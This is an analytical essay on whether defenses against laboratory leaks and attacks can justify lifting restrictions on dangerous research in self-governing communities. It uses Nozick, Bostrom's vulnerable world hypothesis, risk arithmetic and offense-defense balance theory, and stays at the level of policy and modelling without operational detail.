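# Can defensive resilience replace restrictions on communities' dangerous research?

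## What is the proposal, and what would it spare communities?

Some research can hurt people who live far from the laboratory. The familiar response is restriction, meaning rules that ban, license or monitor a line of research for everyone so that fewer accidents and attacks start. An alternative is resilience, the ability to block, absorb and recover from an accident or attack that has already started. Choosing between the two is hardest where many self-governing communities live side by side and each sets its own rules on research, because a restriction can protect all of them only if it binds all of them.

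A community's members might vote to permit work on enhanced pathogens. Its laboratory could then breed strains of bird flu that spread more easily than the natural virus, hoping to learn which mutations to watch for and to prepare vaccines early. If the virus got out, neighboring communities would catch it too, even though they had no vote. Research of this kind has been done before. According to Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter on technologies that let small groups do great harm, two laboratories in 2011 identified a variant of the H5N1 bird flu virus that passed through the air between ferrets. The natural virus does not spread this way between humans. The neighbors would have reason to worry even if nobody meant harm. According to the same chapter, Dugway Proving Ground, a US military site, mistakenly sent live anthrax spores instead of dead ones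 to laboratories across eight states in 2015.

Harm of this sort, which falls on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, is a spillover.

### Many communities, few common rules

The best-known case for letting communities differ this much is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats the single chapter of its third part, "A Framework for Utopia", as a separate argument for the minimal state that the rest of the book defends. Nozick thought that people differ too much for any single society to suit them all, so he described a setting for many communities rather than an ideal society. People may found whatever community they like, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. A commune may require every member to share equally, and a strict town may decide which books circulate, but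 neither may force its way of life on anyone else.

The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, calls the minimal state that guards this arrangement a "meta-association", within which all the other associations operate. Its central authority stops communities from seizing one another, settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and protects each person's right to leave. These few binding rules are the shared minimal framework, and the self-governing groups that live under it are autonomous communities.

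Nozick arrived at the framework through a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a new world into being and move there. Bader points out that the analogy with real life breaks down because imagined worlds are isolated, while real associations affect each other. Bader goes on to discuss coercion, as when a community keeps its members by force. A laboratory leak affects other communities in a different way, and exit is little help against it. In Nozick's scheme, people try out communities and abandon the bad ones, so failed experiments empty and good ones are imitated. That works as long as a failure stays roughly where it happened, but people can't escape a pandemic by moving to another community.

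In an earlier chapter, Nozick laid out three ways the framework's authority could respond to a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. It can prohibit the risky act, permit it provided that the risk-taker compensates whoever gets hurt, or permit it provided that the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed, hurt or not. Compensation appeals to people who want few common rules, since the community can keep its laboratory as long as it pays. But money does not compensate the dead, and it is hard to imagine a community that could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Nozick himself worried about people who impose risks they could never pay for, and he asked why others should bear the costs of their freedom. Without compensation, the remaining option is some form of control in advance, which adds to the common rules.

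### The vulnerable world hypothesis

How long the list might get depends on how bad a spillover could be. In his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asked readers to suppose that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, no government could have kept the secret for long or rid the world of glass, and someone in each of hundreds of cities would eventually have tried it.

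His hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one such ball. Stated more carefully, it says that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
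2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are in play.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold well below extinction. He wanted to know how bad things would have to get before people who distrust surveillance, or who value living in a sovereign state, could reasonably accept the alternative.

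Bostrom's article sorts vulnerabilities into several types. The closest to the bird flu laboratory is a scenario he calls "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people working for a year can make an agent that kills billions from a single point of release. Bostrom thought that under the default condition, civilization would probably last only a few years after that became possible.

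He also concluded that, against such an agent, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the machinery of control. A state that declined because it prized personal freedom, or because its constitution protected privacy, would be a delinquent, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. Applying the same reasoning to an autonomous community creates a difficulty for Nozick's framework, because the community's right to be different would end where its differences touched on dangerous knowledge.

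Bostrom called it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He did not judge whether the protection would be worth the loss of freedom.

### From reporting to surveillance

The rules that neighbors might demand of the bird flu community vary widely in how much they would burden it. The list below orders them from lightest to heaviest.

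1. Reporting. The community tells the others which pathogens its laboratories hold, what the researchers do with them, and when something goes wrong. The work goes on.
2. Licensing. The laboratory needs permission from outside, and whoever grants it can set conditions. Bostrom's suggestions include background checks and monitoring of staff in some kinds of biological laboratory, and license requirements that would discourage amateurs from tinkering with organisms at home.
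3. Control of materials. Researchers may work only with what approved suppliers will provide. Bostrom would rather have a small number of closely monitored firms make DNA to order than let anybody buy a synthesis machine. This does nothing, as he notes, where the ingredients are already everywhere.
4. Bans. The line of research stops in every community, whatever its members voted. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a ban on weapons, covering their development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling, but the Foresight Institute observes that no one has the means to monitor compliance with it.
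5. Continuous surveillance. Bostrom illustrated this with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and audio without pause. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. By his reckoning, at around $140 per person a year the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

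The first four rules mainly affect laboratories, their staff and their suppliers. Surveillance affects everyone, including residents who do no research, and it exposes the rest of a community's way of life along with its research. Bans also create some pressure for surveillance, because people tend to demand checks when they can't tell whether a ban is being followed. The smaller the equipment, the more intrusive those checks have to be.

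Bostrom considered building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a danger appeared. He granted that this would still bring some of the harms of the full system, because an oppressive government could take over the equipment.

### Prevention, resilience and the proposal

Nozick's discussion of risk contains a simple tool for separating the two ways of protecting the neighbors. He considered measuring a risky act by its expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

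expected harm = *p* × *h*

He could find no principled place to set a limit on this quantity, but it still helps distinguish prevention from resilience. Prevention, such as a background check on a laboratory worker, lowers *p*, the chance that a dangerous release or attack starts. A stock of respirators in the next town is resilience because it lowers *h*, the damage once a release or attack has started.

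Prevention and restriction overlap, but some prevention is voluntary, as when a laboratory chooses to install a second airlock. Resilience can also involve compulsion, as it did with vaccine mandates during the Covid pandemic.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrated a resilient society in *d/acc* (2025) by imagining a new virus in 2042. Within a day of its sequencing, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment are due within weeks. Most people do nothing special and rely on filtered indoor air. Sixty per cent follow a basic routine of masking when the tester beeps and staying home when they test positive. This brings transmission below one new infection per case, and a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid is gone in two months. The story is fiction, so it isn't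 evidence of what defenses can achieve. But the defenses it describes don't depend on where the virus came from, so people could use the same filters and masks against a strain that had escaped from the community next door.

Now the proposal can be stated exactly. *If defenses make the spillovers from a line of research survivable, then any restriction whose justification was that such a spillover would not be survivable loses that justification.*

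The proposal is conditional on defenses that already work, not promised ones. It also keeps any restriction that rests on other grounds. For instance, neighbors would still want reporting from a community they no longer feared, because it gives defenders early warning. But Bostrom's case for surveillance of whole populations depends on the prospect of devastation, so a community with good enough defenses around it could question whether that surveillance was still needed.

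A spillover is "survivable" if civilization can recover from it, but it can still kill a great many people and wrong every one of them. Survivability is also a weaker standard than avoiding what Bostrom calls devastation. A plague that killed 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation, yet the survivors might well rebuild. Someone who accepts the proposal therefore has to say which standard the defenses must meet.

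Bostrom distinguished between stabilizing a vulnerable world, which means leaving the default condition through stronger policing or governance, and closing the vulnerability itself. A vulnerability closes when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the danger from doing unacceptable damage. The proposal relies on this second route, but Bostrom thought such protection might not exist for some dangers, possibly including nuclear weapons.

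The idea is older than his article. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler warned that artificial replicators could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage, a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes. He proposed "active shields", which the Foresight Institute describes as a deployed network of systems that detect attacks and react to them, so that an attack fails even when nobody could stop it from starting. A writer in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal" but admitted that he had struggled to find a viable alternative.

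In 2002 Bostrom proposed a broader principle, differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, dealt mainly with speeding up the protective ones. The essay launched d/acc, or defensive acceleration, a program to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Buterin later conceded that it had offered no specific strategy for slowing dangerous technologies. In his 2025 follow-up, he quoted the description of the freedom tag as an example of where the pursuit of safety can lead when people stop caring whether power is decentralized.

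## How good must defenses be before a restriction can go?

A laboratory virus threatens civilization only if it escapes, spreads faster than quarantines and vaccines can contain it, and then does more damage than the survivors can repair. Strong defenses can make up for weak prevention, but how much depends on how the probabilities of these three events combine.

### Three layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger must get through before it kills everyone. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. They write the risk as a product:

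risk of extinction = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly than the proposal, which counts everything that helps once a release has started, including their response layer. Their *e* also covers only extinction, but the proposal needs to replace it with a larger number, the probability that a global catastrophe overwhelms recovery.

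Because the three numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Lowering *c* from 2 to 1 per cent reduces the risk as much as lowering *g* from 80 to 40 per cent, though the change in *g* is forty times bigger in percentage points. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times one could halve each probability. The answer depends on the danger. Once a large asteroid has struck, almost nothing can keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Defenders have more chances to stop a leaked virus, because an epidemic grows in steps and they can intervene at each one, though a long incubation period can hide the early steps. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping the danger, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect the cheap measures in any single layer to run out, so a large enough budget should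 cover all three.

Their budget includes only financial costs. A restriction also reduces communities' freedom, so people who value that freedom might pay much more for defenses to avoid the restriction.

### A hundred communities

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a hundred autonomous communities do dangerous research, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of releasing a pathogen that will cause a global catastrophe unless defenses stop it. Assume too that releases are independent and that communities don't become more careless once they feel protected.

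Over 50 years, any single community has about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and its members could honestly believe that their laboratory is safe. But the hundred together can expect 5 releases (100 × 50 × 1/1,000), and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

Suppose the communities want to keep the 50-year risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent. With 5 expected releases and no restrictions, defenses can let through about 1 release in 500, because 5 × 1/500 = 0.01. They must therefore stop 99.8 per cent of releases. If restrictions first cut releases tenfold, the expected number falls to 0.5, and defenses need to stop only 98 per cent, or all but 1 in 50. A defense that misses 1 release in 500 is ten times as good as one that misses 1 in 50, even though the two percentages are close. The communities must cut the expected number of catastrophes by a factor of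 500, and they can do this through prevention, defense, or a combination of the two.

Economists call the two sides of this trade "self-protection," which makes a loss less likely, and "self-insurance," which makes it smaller (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*). Replacing a house's old wiring is self-protection, and installing sprinklers is self-insurance. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker worked out how much self-protection is optimal and how that amount changes once people can buy insurance. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* later applied the distinction to countries that invest in their own security.

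In the simplest case, prevention and defense are substitutes. Good sprinklers make new wiring less valuable, because the fire that the wiring prevents would have done less damage. Likewise, if the communities' defenses stop 90 per cent of releases, the tenfold restriction lowers the 50-year risk from 39 per cent to 5 per cent, but if they stop 99.8 per cent, it lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The communities give up the same research in both cases, but they gain much less safety from doing so when defenses are better.

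Prevention and defense become complements when neither can reach the target alone. Suppose the best possible defenses stop 98 per cent of releases, and the most effective enforceable restriction cuts the number of releases tenfold. The defenses alone leave a risk of almost 10 per cent, the restriction alone leaves 39 per cent, and both together leave 1 per cent. Prevention can also make defenses work better, since hospitals and vaccine factories that could handle one outbreak in a decade might fail if two came in the same year. Communities that shared the cost of defenses could also charge more to members with careless laboratories, giving them a reason to improve, just as an insurer that charges less for a house with sound wiring gives the owner a reason to rewire.

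### When the defenses fail together

Defenses share suppliers, power grids and scientific assumptions, so a single cause can defeat many of them at once. This is called a common-mode failure. The discussion so far has left it out by treating the outcome of each release as independent of the others.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes a case from nuclear power, where engineers rely heavily on backup systems. On June 9, 1985, a main feedwater pump shut down at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Equipment malfunctioned twelve times in the next twenty minutes, and several of these malfunctions were common-mode failures. The main and auxiliary feedwater systems both went offline, and the operators could not restart them from the control room. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates, as if the systems failed independently, would have badly underestimated the chance of losing both.

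The product *c* × *g* × *e* can account for this, because *g* and *e* are already defined for cases where the earlier layers have failed. The error comes from using figures from times when everything else was working. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an everyday example of the same mistake: keeping the plan for a power outage on a computer.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the communities' defenses do not work at all against this class of pathogen, perhaps because they all depend on a vaccine that it evades. The chance of at least one release over 50 years is about 99.3 per cent, so the risk of catastrophe is nearly 5 per cent even if the defenses are otherwise perfect. The table shows how much the communities would have to reduce releases to hold the 50-year risk at 1 per cent.

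| Share of releases that defenses normally stop | Cut needed if failures are independent | Cut needed with a 5% chance of total failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500-fold | 500-fold |
| 90% | 50-fold | about 70-fold |
| 98% | 10-fold | 33-fold |
| 99% | 5-fold | 28-fold |
| 99.8% | none | 23-fold |
| 100% | none | 22-fold |

In the right-hand column, improving everyday performance soon brings little further benefit. Going from 99 per cent to perfection only lowers the necessary cut from 28-fold to 22-fold. Reducing the chance of total failure would help far more. If that chance fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, otherwise perfect defenses would just meet the target with no restriction. For some hazards, the chance of total failure may be close to 100 per cent, which would leave prevention as the only option.

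It would also be hard to show that defenses stop 99.8 per cent of releases. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 release in 500 gets through, we would have to see the defenses stop about 1,500 releases in a row. At 5 releases every 50 years, that would take 15,000 years. The evidence therefore has to come from drills and from tests of the parts, such as filters and vaccines. Tests of single parts are least likely to reveal weaknesses that the parts share.

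### Trial and error, or ruin

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, would probably have distrusted a demand for that much proof. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his definition of resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". He called the alternative anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage.

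He objected to anticipation mainly because nobody can tell which of many imagined dangers will turn out to be real. Precautions against the wrong ones use up resources that a society will need when real dangers arrive. He also argued that wealth makes people safer because it gives them spare capacity. He compared the Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua, which killed far more people.

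Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a magazine after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, wrote that there is no learning without error, and that people who must know how everything will turn out can't do anything new. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his later book, presents learning from error as an advantage of free and decentralized societies, where many people take small steps into the unknown, some come to harm, and everyone else finds out where the hazards are. Nozick had much the same hope for his communities.

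Suppose that some of the dangerous research in the hundred communities leads to better vaccines, which raise the share of releases that defenses stop from 98 to 99 per cent. The share that gets through falls by half, so the research makes everyone safer as long as it less than doubles the number of releases. Banning the research because of accidents alone would overlook this benefit.

But trial and error works only when people can recover from the errors. In the example, every release that gets through is a global catastrophe, so the communities can't improve by learning from many small failures. Hidden Cove points out that Wildavsky's account of resilience assumes a functioning society, with markets and institutions to spread the lessons of failure, and a bad enough spillover would take those away.

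In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky himself wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he suggested guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So it seems fair to read Wildavsky as an opponent of restriction in general who would make an exception for an engineered pandemic, if he believed the danger was real.

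According to Martin Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety*, anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic, but it is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones, so a general capacity for emergency response may be more cost-effective for those. By this rule, an engineered virus calls for general defenses, but its unfamiliarity also makes it hard to rule out that those defenses would fail completely.

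Taleb, Read and colleagues make the opposing argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They start from a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. If someone repeatedly takes a small chance of ruin, the probability of eventual ruin approaches 1. Because the harm is permanent, they treat it as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. They therefore require anyone who proposes an activity with a suspected risk of ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

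Taleb and colleagues limit this demand to harm that is both systemic and irreversible. They would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear energy in small quantities, because its accidents can stay local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, because those can spread uncontrollably. How the rule applies seems to depend heavily on who decides which harms are systemic, though a pandemic pathogen is a clearer case of systemic harm than either nuclear energy or modified crops.

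The argument sets a very demanding standard in this example. A risk of 1 per cent per 50 years adds up to nearly 10 per cent over 500 years and 63 per cent over 5,000 years. By this standard, even the communities' target is too lax.

The restricted world fails the same test. A tenfold cut in releases still leaves some chance of ruin, and if any such chance is infinitely bad, the argument gives no basis for ranking the restricted world above the unrestricted one. Taleb and colleagues allow that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but no new laboratory has a record like that. Ruin is also not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the communities' risk were 1 per cent over the first 50 years and halved in each 50 years after that, the total over all future time would stay below 2 per cent. The sensible lesson from the ruin argument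 may be that each generation should be required to have better defenses than the last.

Taleb and colleagues also give the proposal some support. One of the two policies they favor is to build barriers that stop shocks from spreading, so that people can explore locally and do only local harm. The ability to close a border or live off a separate food supply would be such a barrier. But they are suspicious of fighting a risk with interventions, which can create new systemic risks, and would often rather remove the dangerous activity. A novel protective technology that every community had to adopt might therefore worry them almost as much as the research.

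Arguments from both sides support the communities building different defenses from one another, which should lower the 5 per cent chance of total failure. Wildavsky warned that when large organizations take over preventing every conceivable risk, they also concentrate the response, which makes an unexpected event more likely to be catastrophic. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point with the nineteenth-century potato famine, when reliance on a single crop raised the risk of ruin. Varied defenses make it more likely that some communities survive an outbreak, but would not necessarily contain it, since a virus can still spread through the communities whose defenses fail. Taleb and colleagues add that where risks remain correlated, total exposure needs to come down, which for the communities means fewer releases.

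### The necessity test

When a law limits a right, courts in many countries ask whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. If one would, the law fails. This necessity test is usually part of a longer test in which courts also ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the law advances it, and whether the law's benefits outweigh the harm it does. Canada's Supreme Court adopted a well-known version in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), which requires a law to impair the right as little as possible.

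Public health ethics has a similar rule. The Siracusa Principles, which experts in international law drew up in 1984, permit governments to limit rights in order to protect public health, but only by means no more restrictive than necessary. If infected people would stay home when asked and compensated for lost wages, a health officer should not lock them in.

The milder measure has to work, however. If the communities' defenses stop 99.8 per cent of releases and never fail together, the tenfold restriction is unnecessary and should go. If they stop 98 per cent, the tenfold restriction passes the test, but a hundredfold one would fail it. With the 5 per cent chance of total failure included, even the communities with the better defenses need a 23-fold cut. The test therefore allows restrictions to loosen gradually as defenses improve.

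It is also a reason to avoid rules that are broader than necessary. Suppose that ten of the hundred communities account for nine-tenths of the expected releases. Ending the dangerous work in those ten would achieve the full tenfold cut, so the laboratories in the other ninety would not need to close. Where licensing would reduce releases as much as a ban, licensing is preferable.

It can be hard to decide whether a restriction or a defense is milder, because they burden different people. A license mostly burdens the laboratory, while respirators, indoor air filters and vaccination programs burden the neighbors, who have to pay for them and sometimes put up with them. If the defenses depend on compulsory masking in a hundred communities, a license for one laboratory may be the less restrictive option. The proposal is most attractive where the defenses work without people having to do much.

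The most important disagreement may be over who carries the burden of proof. In rights cases, the government must usually justify the restriction. Taleb and colleagues would instead require the researchers to prove that their work is safe. No record of real releases could establish whether defenses stop 99.8 per cent of them, so whichever side carries the burden is likely to lose. A workable rule would probably require less than proof, such as independent tests of each defense and a serious search for causes that could disable several defenses at once.

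### Survivable and permissible

So far we have considered only catastrophes large enough to overwhelm recovery. Suppose defenses ensure that no release ever endangers civilization, but each one still kills a million people outside the community where it began. With 5 releases expected over 50 years, that makes 5 million expected deaths, or an average of 100,000 a year. The communities would have met the survivability standard, but it is hard to believe their neighbors would be satisfied.

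Someone might reply that in a world of 8 billion people, this comes to an annual risk of about 1 in 80,000 for each person. People impose small risks on one another all the time without asking, for example by driving, and a society that prohibited every such risk would prohibit almost everything. I think no community can claim a right to be free of all risk from others.

The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks. Drivers impose similar risks on each other and share the benefits of the roads, whereas a community without a laboratory bears the risk of its neighbor's research, had no vote on it, and may gain nothing from it. Road accidents also stay small, as Taleb and colleagues point out, because one person's mistake does not spread to everyone else. Compensation could not make up for the deaths, either. Cook and Graham, in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, treat the loss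 of irreplaceable things as a separate problem in the economics of insurance.

Even people who dislike control would probably accept it to prevent disasters much smaller than the collapse of civilization. Bostrom presumed that they would accept much more surveillance if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a single region.

Survivable spillovers can also become unsurvivable when they come close together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone, because the first weakens the defenses against the second. In the example, a release has a 39 per cent chance of being followed by another within five years, or 5 per cent with the tenfold restriction. Defenses therefore have to work even for people still recovering from the previous spillover.

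The communities need a separate limit for harm that civilization would survive. If they limited expected deaths among outsiders from dangerous research to 1,000 a year, for instance, they would have to reduce the 100,000 expected deaths in the example a hundredfold. They could do this partly by detecting outbreaks earlier and partly by reducing the number of releases. They would then apply the necessity test again with the new aim. Licensing the laboratories might well be justified, even after better defenses meant that monitoring whole populations no longer was.

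## What decides whether attack or defense has the advantage?

The hundred communities could drop their restrictions if their defenses stopped 99.8 percent of releases and never failed together. Whether they could afford defenses that good depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the attacker's cost of doing a given harm relative to the defender's cost of preventing it. If it takes $3 million of weapons to overcome $1 million of fortifications, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. If a saboteur with $10,000 can do damage that would cost $10 million to prevent, the balance is 1:1,000 and favors attack.

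The idea that attack or defense can have the advantage comes from the study of war between states, so most of the theory concerns armies and borders. Much of it still helps with viruses and software, but it fits accidents less well.

### Jervis's two questions

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis published an article on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. The neighbors arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted a war. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counted the article among the most influential on international relations in 25 years.

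He asked two questions about any such situation: whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether neighbors can tell a state's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

When defense has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's new weapons for less than the rival paid, so arms races tend to die down. When attack has the advantage, even a peaceful state may decide to strike first. It also matters whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that builds only fortresses, which can't cross a border, shows that it isn't planning an invasion, and one that starts buying heavy mobile guns gives its neighbors some warning. Combining the answers to these two questions, which side has the advantage and whether the weapons can be told apart, gives four situations.

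| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors can't tell defensive means from offensive ones | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly secure |
| Neighbors can tell them apart | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can identify each other and get warning | Safest: protection threatens nobody, and aggression fails |

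Air filters belong in the bottom row because they can't be used as weapons. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism an ability it lacked, belongs in the top row. One example is the bird flu work on ferrets. Supporters value this research for surveillance and vaccines, but the same experiment produces a dangerous strain and shows others how to make it. A community planning an attack would hire the same specialists, buy the same equipment and give the same explanation as one working on defense.

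Inspectors could check whether a laboratory is well contained and whether its results reach vaccine makers. These checks would help identify careless laboratories, but a patient attacker could pass them. A laboratory's findings are also quicker to use for harm than for protection, because an attacker needs to make only one batch of the virus, while defenders have to turn the findings into vaccines for millions of people.

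Even purely protective equipment can help an aggressor. Jervis noted that criminals as well as police officers can wear bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. By the same reasoning, a community that held the only vaccine against its own strain would alarm its neighbors, even if it had made the vaccine out of caution. Sharing the vaccine could reassure them.

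### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why the balance often changes when attacker and defender increase their spending in the same proportion. If the balance is 3:1, so that $3 million of weapons beats $1 million of fortifications, $6 million may still not beat $2 million. An attacker can go around the end of a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the outcome might have been notably better for the defense if both sides had had twice the resources.

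They describe a conflict with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any combination of spending:

expected success = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *A* is what the attacker invests and *D* is what the defender invests. The formula gives either how much the attacker must invest to reach a given level of success or how well the attacker does at a given ratio of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how these results change as both sides invest more. In both cases they modeled, growing investment first favors attack and later favors defense.

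**Ground invasion.** An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, but beyond a certain density they get in each other's way. Call the largest force that can usefully fight at one point "one unit". Defenders have the benefit of cover, so suppose that each defending soldier at the point of attack costs the attacker two soldiers. At each point, then,

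force that breaks through = attackers there − 2 × defenders there

or zero if the result is negative. The total is the sum over all ten points. These are the values that Garfinkel and Dafoe use in their own illustration, and their formula gives the following results.

| Defender's total force | Force that breaks through if the attacker's total is equal | Force the attacker needs to get one unit through |
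|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | no force is enough |

Suppose a defender spreads its army evenly across ten points, and an attacker can send at most one unit to each point. If each side has one unit, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point, so the attacker can send its whole army to one point and get most of it through. Doubling both armies helps the attacker, who can now break through in two places. But once the defender has five units, it can post half a unit at every point, which is enough to make the invasion fail however large the attacker's army is.

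The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point on the front as alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not change the basic pattern, and a much more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues produces the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate it with the 1944 Normandy landings. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, which forced it to spread its troops over many possible sites. With far larger armies on both sides, Germany might have defended every plausible landing site, and with far smaller ones, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything.

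**Software vulnerabilities.** A zero-day is a flaw in software that its developers and users don't know about. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a system has *N* flaws, that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort, and that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker can then expect to hold

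*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero-days, where *A* and *D* are the numbers of flaws that the attacker and the defenders find. With ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten.

A simplified version of this model shows how likely the attacker is to have any way in at all. Suppose that a system has ten flaws and that each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker has a usable flaw if it finds one and the defender misses it, which happens with probability *x*(1 − *x*) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker holds at least one is therefore

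1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^10

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker holds at least one flaw the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, the system becomes less safe at first. When each side finds 90 per cent of the flaws, the system is only as safe as it was when each found 10 per cent. Both sides would have to find 99.9 per cent of the flaws to bring the attacker's chance of success down to 1 per cent.

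These figures depend mostly on the assumption that the defender fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it. In practice many organizations are slow to install patches, which leaves known flaws open to attack. The example also assumes that all ten flaws are equally hard to find, that fixing them creates no new ones, and that the two sides search independently. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They think defense would gain a decisive advantage if tools ever let defenders find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

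In earlier, more pessimistic work, Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so fixing those flaws removes few of the ones attackers would use. This holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find nearly all of them.

### When more spending does not help

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

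1. A defender who fully covers a weak point makes it nearly useless to the attacker.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
3. With less investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one weak point that the defender has covered poorly.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but getting through in even one place does real harm.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover everything. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works nine times in ten. On average, one missile gets through if ten come and ten get through if a hundred come, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way and might hit friendly forces. In this case, growth on both sides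 seems to favor the attacker at every scale.

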